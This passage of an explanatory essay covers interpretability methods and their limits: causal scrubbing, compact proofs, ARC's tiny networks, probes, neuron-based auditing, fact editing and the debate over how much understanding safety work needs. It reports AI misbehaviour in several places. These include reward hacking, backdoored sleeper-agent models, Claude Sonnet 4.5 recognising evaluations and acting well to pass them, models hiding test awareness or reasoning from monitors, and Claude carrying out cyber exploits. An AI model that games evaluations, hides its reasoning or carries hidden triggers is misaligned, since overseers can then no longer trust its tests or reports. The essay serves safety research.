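If one layer's output depends on two numbers only through their sum, its activations for 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 on a 12-hour clock should be interchangeable. Replacing the first activation with the second should leave the right answer's logit about the same in a Clock network, but would halve it in a Pizza network, because the midpoint of 2 and 6 is closer to the centre than the midpoint of 4 and 4. Checking only the final answer might miss this difference.

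Causal scrubbing is stricter than ordinary ablation because it also tests what an explanation leaves out. If the explanation doesn't mention a unit, researchers may replace that unit's activation with one from any input. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the goal in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as evaluating hypotheses about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. Redwood Research used the method to refine its understanding of a small language model that continues repeated text and a network that checks whether brackets match.

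A good score has to be judged together with how specific the hypothesis is. A hypothesis that every activation depends on every detail of the input allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to show that the network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs. Running a small network on every input gives the exact share, so the proof has to be quicker than that. It can only be quicker if the explanation captures something true about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can grade any causal explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

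For the shuffling networks, Wu and colleagues' program used the explanation to build an idealized copy of the network. It calculated the right answer's lead in the copy, and then the most that the real network could differ from the copy. If the lead is 5 and the difference can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be correct. If the difference could reduce it by 6, the program can't guarantee anything for that input. The program checks the copy against the real weights, so it won't give a false guarantee even if the explanation is wrong.

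Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Their own explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Stander and colleagues' explanation | 0% | not reported |

The 50.4% is an average across networks, about half of which got a guarantee near 100% while the rest got nothing. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for certain pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so without the proofs it would have been easy to believe that the new explanation covered all of them.

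A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation. Stander and colleagues' observations were correct, and Wu and colleagues concede that a less pessimistic proof based on them might have given a higher guarantee. Compact proofs and interventions therefore complement each other, since a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation and a failed intervention is strong evidence against one.

### A network with 432 parameters

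The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses a related standard. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), an explanation of a network is a way to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

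ARC released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. In the family ARC has studied longest, each network receives a list of numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. ARC calculated from the weights that it should make about one mistake in 13,000 runs, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to give an equally accurate estimate. The next network reads three numbers and has 32 parameters, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands this one.

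The third has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC identified what 5 of the neurons do. One holds roughly the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent. Others leave out a different number, take the largest of the rest, and subtract the latest number. These quantities are useful because leaving out the largest number in a list makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

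But the trained network differs from the hand-built one. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in its own design. ARC also couldn't use what it knew to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy well. Running the network on a sample of 10,000 random lists would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and ARC says that matching sampling by reasoning from the weights would be a major breakthrough. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's Jacob Hilton still called these models uninterpreted.

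ARC's standard shows how much of the explanation is missing, which a list of described neurons wouldn't. It is also unusually demanding. Many people would say that someone who can name the roles of 5 out of 16 neurons, and build a better network on the same principle, understands a good deal.

### Why large models are out of reach

All of these successes depend on advantages that researchers don't have with a language model. There are only 14,400 pairs of shuffles, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts. Mathematicians also already understood addition and shuffles thoroughly, so the researchers knew what kinds of structure to look for, but there is no comparable theory of how to answer a question about Texas.

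Another obstacle is small deviations from an explanation that follow no pattern anyone can exploit. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which introduced the method on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, calls these errors "structureless". A proof has to allow for the worst case at every layer, and these worst cases compound. If each layer could double the error from the layer before, 32 layers could multiply it by about four billion. The real errors would probably mostly cancel, but a proof can't rely on that. The paper suggests settling for estimates of what typically happens, which is close to what ARC is trying to do.

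ARC's own method for its smallest network has a similar problem. It divides the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves simply and checks each region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. Causal scrubbing requires less computing, but it needs a hypothesis about everything that matters to a behaviour. The circuits researchers have found in language models usually take the attention patterns as given or leave part of the activity unexplained.

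Méloux and colleagues point out that some random controls need no retraining and at most one extra run of the model, so there is little reason to leave them out. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits to check whether each preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models work in the same way without first interpreting how either works, and demonstrates it on toy models and pretrained language models.

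ARC hopes to automate the search for its estimates. A program that could predict a large model's accuracy from its weights would pass ARC's test even if no person could understand how it did so. ARC accepts this and says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps shouldn't be called interpretability.

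## Using partial knowledge of a model, and where it fails

Partial knowledge of a model can be useful even when nobody can explain how it produces its outputs. Companies already use activations to flag dangerous requests, change a model's behaviour and look for hidden flaws. How much an investigator needs to know depends on the task, and showing that a model will not do something requires the most knowledge.

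### What different tasks require

If a pattern of activations reliably accompanies harmful requests, an engineer can use it to detect them without knowing whether the model itself uses it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as the first stage of a cascade, in which later checks take more compute. Suppose a probe takes a thousandth as much compute as a language-model classifier and passes 5% of requests on to it. The cascade then takes about 5.1% as much compute as running the classifier on every request.

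Other alarms monitor the model's own behavior. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a detector that uses the activations of "safety neurons" to predict, before a model starts writing, whether its response will be harmful. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a loophole instead of doing the task. Despite that title, a signal that accompanies reward hacking doesn't by itself show that the model knows what it is doing, but the signal works as an alarm whether or not the model knows.

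To change a model's behaviour, an engineer needs to know more than which neurons correlate with it. They also need to know what changing those neurons does, including the side effects. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the key neurons for safety overlapped considerably with those for helpfulness. When the researchers activated the shared neurons the way helpfulness training does, the models became less safe, and activating them the way safety training does made the models less helpful. Somebody who knew them only as safety neurons wouldn't have expected changes to them to affect helpfulness.

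An auditor looking for hidden flaws can use leads that are sometimes false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Still, when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions pointed to cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers then checked those cases with other methods.

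| Task | What can be enough | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag harmful text | A correlate | Error rates on realistic, labelled text |
| Change a behaviour | A unit or direction with a known effect | The model's behaviour afterwards, including on unrelated tasks |
| Find a hidden flaw | A lead | A second, independent method |
| Show that a flaw is absent | An account that covers every relevant input | Predictions for inputs unlike those already tested |

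### Neurons as ready-made tools

Probes have to be trained on labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders have to learn a dictionary. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap asked whether a model's own neurons could do the same jobs without any extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons in open models based on the passages that activated them most, their written descriptions and the words that the J-lens assigned to their output vectors.

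The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They should therefore be most useful for detecting a new kind of misuse, before anyone has collected examples of it.

Neurons did better at steering, where adding their output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Wu, Zhao and Chen had failed to produce concepts with single selective neurons, perhaps because they chose neurons only by their responses. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what each neuron adds to the output.

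To audit finetuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Researchers had planted flaws in the finetuned models. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some of the methods used only the weights, so the auditor didn't have to guess the trigger.

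Finetuning mostly seemed to reuse functions that the neurons already had, so old descriptions of them may still apply. But the method needs the original model for comparison, and it can't reveal a flaw that was there before finetuning.

Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on a test of that knowledge shows only that the model doesn't give the answers when the questions are asked in that form, so a developer needs further evidence to claim that the knowledge is gone.

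### Where a fact seems to be and where to change it

Researchers can easily confuse hiding with removing because they can change an answer without touching the units that normally produce it. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that finding where a model stores a fact may help little with editing it. They used causal tracing, which starts with a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and adds noise to its subject, "The Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer gives the right answer. Researchers then restore the original activations one place at a time. The layer where this does most to bring back "Paris" seems to be where the model stores the fact.

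Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results did not help them choose which MLP layer to edit to replace one fact with another, although it was natural to expect the layer identified by tracing to be the best one. They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. For one of these, the tracing results were related to success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

The finding is less strange if we think of the residual stream as a sum. Suppose layer 10 adds 4 to the logit of "Paris". An edit to layer 20 that subtracts 4 from "Paris" and adds 4 to "Rome" changes the answer, even though layer 10 works as before. So the edit's success doesn't show that layer 20 stored the fact. And if a differently worded question doesn't trigger the change in layer 20, the model may answer "Paris" again.

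Later work suggests that the kind of localisation matters. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues compared editing components chosen mainly for their effect on the output with editing components that look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the format of the question changed, and made the old fact harder to restore by further training. This is some of the better evidence that knowing a step in the procedure has practical value beyond knowing which parts matter. It doesn't make editing single neurons more promising, since Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires editing many neurons.

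A unit's description doesn't reliably predict what will happen when somebody turns the unit down, either. A May 2026 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collects ten groups of three to five features whose descriptions look alike, though only one feature in each group affects the answer to a given prompt. In the group for a prompt asking the colour of a sapphire, all three features could be about blue, judging by the words they promote, but the top examples of one aren't specific to blue. The researchers picked these groups because they were confusing, so the groups don't show how common the problem is.

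Anthropic had shown that simple probes can detect "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use a probe direction to switch the backdoors off. They built the direction from the same six questions Anthropic had used and steered 16 backdoored models along it, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

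Even a direction that controls behaviour at one strength may have a different effect at another. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours at four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each produce one behaviour but, when added together, produce an unrelated third. He searched for vectors with these properties, so the result shows only what can happen. Engineers still have good reason to test a steering vector at the exact strength and in the exact combination they plan to use.

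### How a correlate fails on new inputs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a model's lies and collects 200 of its answers. The 100 lies all come from role-play in which the model plays a swindler, and the 100 honest answers come from ordinary questions. A neuron that responds to role-play separates the two sets perfectly, so the researcher mistakes it for a lie detector.

In use, the model gives 1,000 answers, which divide as follows:

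| | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| In role-play (neuron active) | 5 | 95 |
| Elsewhere (neuron silent) | 15 | 885 |

The neuron flags 100 answers, of which 5 are lies, and misses 15 of the 20 lies. The neuron hasn't changed, but role-play and lying occurred together in the first set of answers and mostly don't in the second.

Ablation wouldn't necessarily have exposed the mistake. If switching off the neuron stops the model from role-playing, the lies in the original test disappear too, so the neuron seems to cause them. Adding honest role-play to the test would show whether the neuron responds to lying or to role-play, but only if somebody thinks of adding it. An account of what activates the neuron would have suggested doing so.

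Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT provides a real example of a description that held only for the texts it was based on. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, gives another in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

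Making a correlate readable doesn't necessarily make it more robust. The Google DeepMind team expected a probe using a few readable sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, this expectation was mostly false.

### Why absence is hard to show

An alarm that misses some cases can still be worth having. A claim that a model *never* does something is wrong if there is a single exception. If a behaviour occurs on a share p of inputs, then

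chance of missing it in n independent tests = (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the chance of seeing no case is about 5%. A developer who sees none in 3,000 tests can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. But a model that answers a million questions a day could still show the behaviour nearly a thousand times in that day.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. This assumption fails for a model with a backdoor, because random tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, and for a model that recognises tests. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the model had become better at noticing evaluations and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation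 awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

This is one of the best examples of using partial knowledge. The meaning of the 8% is less clear. The vector only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher, but steering might also have changed other things about the model, as Hewitt's results suggest. The experiment was enough to show that 0% was wrong, which is much easier than finding the right number.

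Evidence from a model's internals that something is absent has the same weakness. When a deception detector doesn't activate, that is reassuring only if it would have activated had the model been deceptive, and nobody knows whether it would for untested kinds of deception. Compact proofs do cover every input, but so far only in tiny networks.

### How much understanding safety work needs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based much of his 2025 case for interpretability on this difficulty. *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit, because a deceitful model would behave well when watched. It also argues that developers can find jailbreaks only by stumbling on them, but might be able to block all of them systematically if they could see inside the model. Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to find a wide range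 of problems, and bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Amodei's main practical evidence was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is evidence that interpretability can provide leads. Detecting most problems would be extremely valuable, but his argument requires more, because the undetected problems could include the deceit he is worried about.

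Hendrycks thinks the mechanistic aim is a mistake. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and he expects large models to be just as hard to explain from the smallest parts up. He adds that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. Any explanation that short must leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. He also points to a decade of methods that generated excitement and then disappointed, including sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

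The compression argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can leave out everything the behaviour doesn't depend on. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because the circuits found so far leave out part of the computation. But it also applies to representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks prefers, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, since those patterns can also fail on new inputs.

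Google DeepMind's team, working inside the field, reached a similar view of full reverse-engineering. In September 2025, Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. In December, when the team made its change of direction public, Nanda, Engels and colleagues argued that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach and that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding.

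They also thought they had been fooling themselves in 2024, when they spent much of their time making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately without knowing how low the error had to be for them to be useful. They now recommend choosing a task, such as suppressing evaluation awareness, where success can be measured and would be real progress. They don't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop, and most researchers had continued it. Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research in 2025, estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering.

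One commenter on the team's post objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by asking how they will pay off, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have done so. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. A third comment, apparently by Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for changing course openly and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, objects more specifically that interpretability methods take more effort than the simpler methods they compete with, which never look inside the model. The work that survives is therefore whatever outperforms those simpler methods, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The reply gives natural language autoencoders as an example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the describing model may invent thoughts that the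 other model never had. This is a serious problem for a monitor that acts on every description, but it matters less in an audit like the one of Claude Opus 4.6, where researchers looked for other evidence.

Anthropic made the clearest change of position in 2026. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term focus on fully understanding models towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The post describes the team's plans and doesn't state Amodei's own view. Nanda's view seems unchanged, since he didn't regard Cammarata's case for legible neurons as a reason to revise the overall picture.

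Lindsey's reasons differ somewhat from Google DeepMind's. He justifies the change by how much safety work now needs interpretability, rather than by the failure of the older programme. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent.

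The team also investigates incidents in which Claude has misbehaved, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. An alarm could have flagged such an incident but couldn't explain it. The investigators need to know which part of the context drove Claude's decision and what would have changed it. This requires a causal explanation of the episode, which a correlate can't provide, but it doesn't require an account of the whole model.
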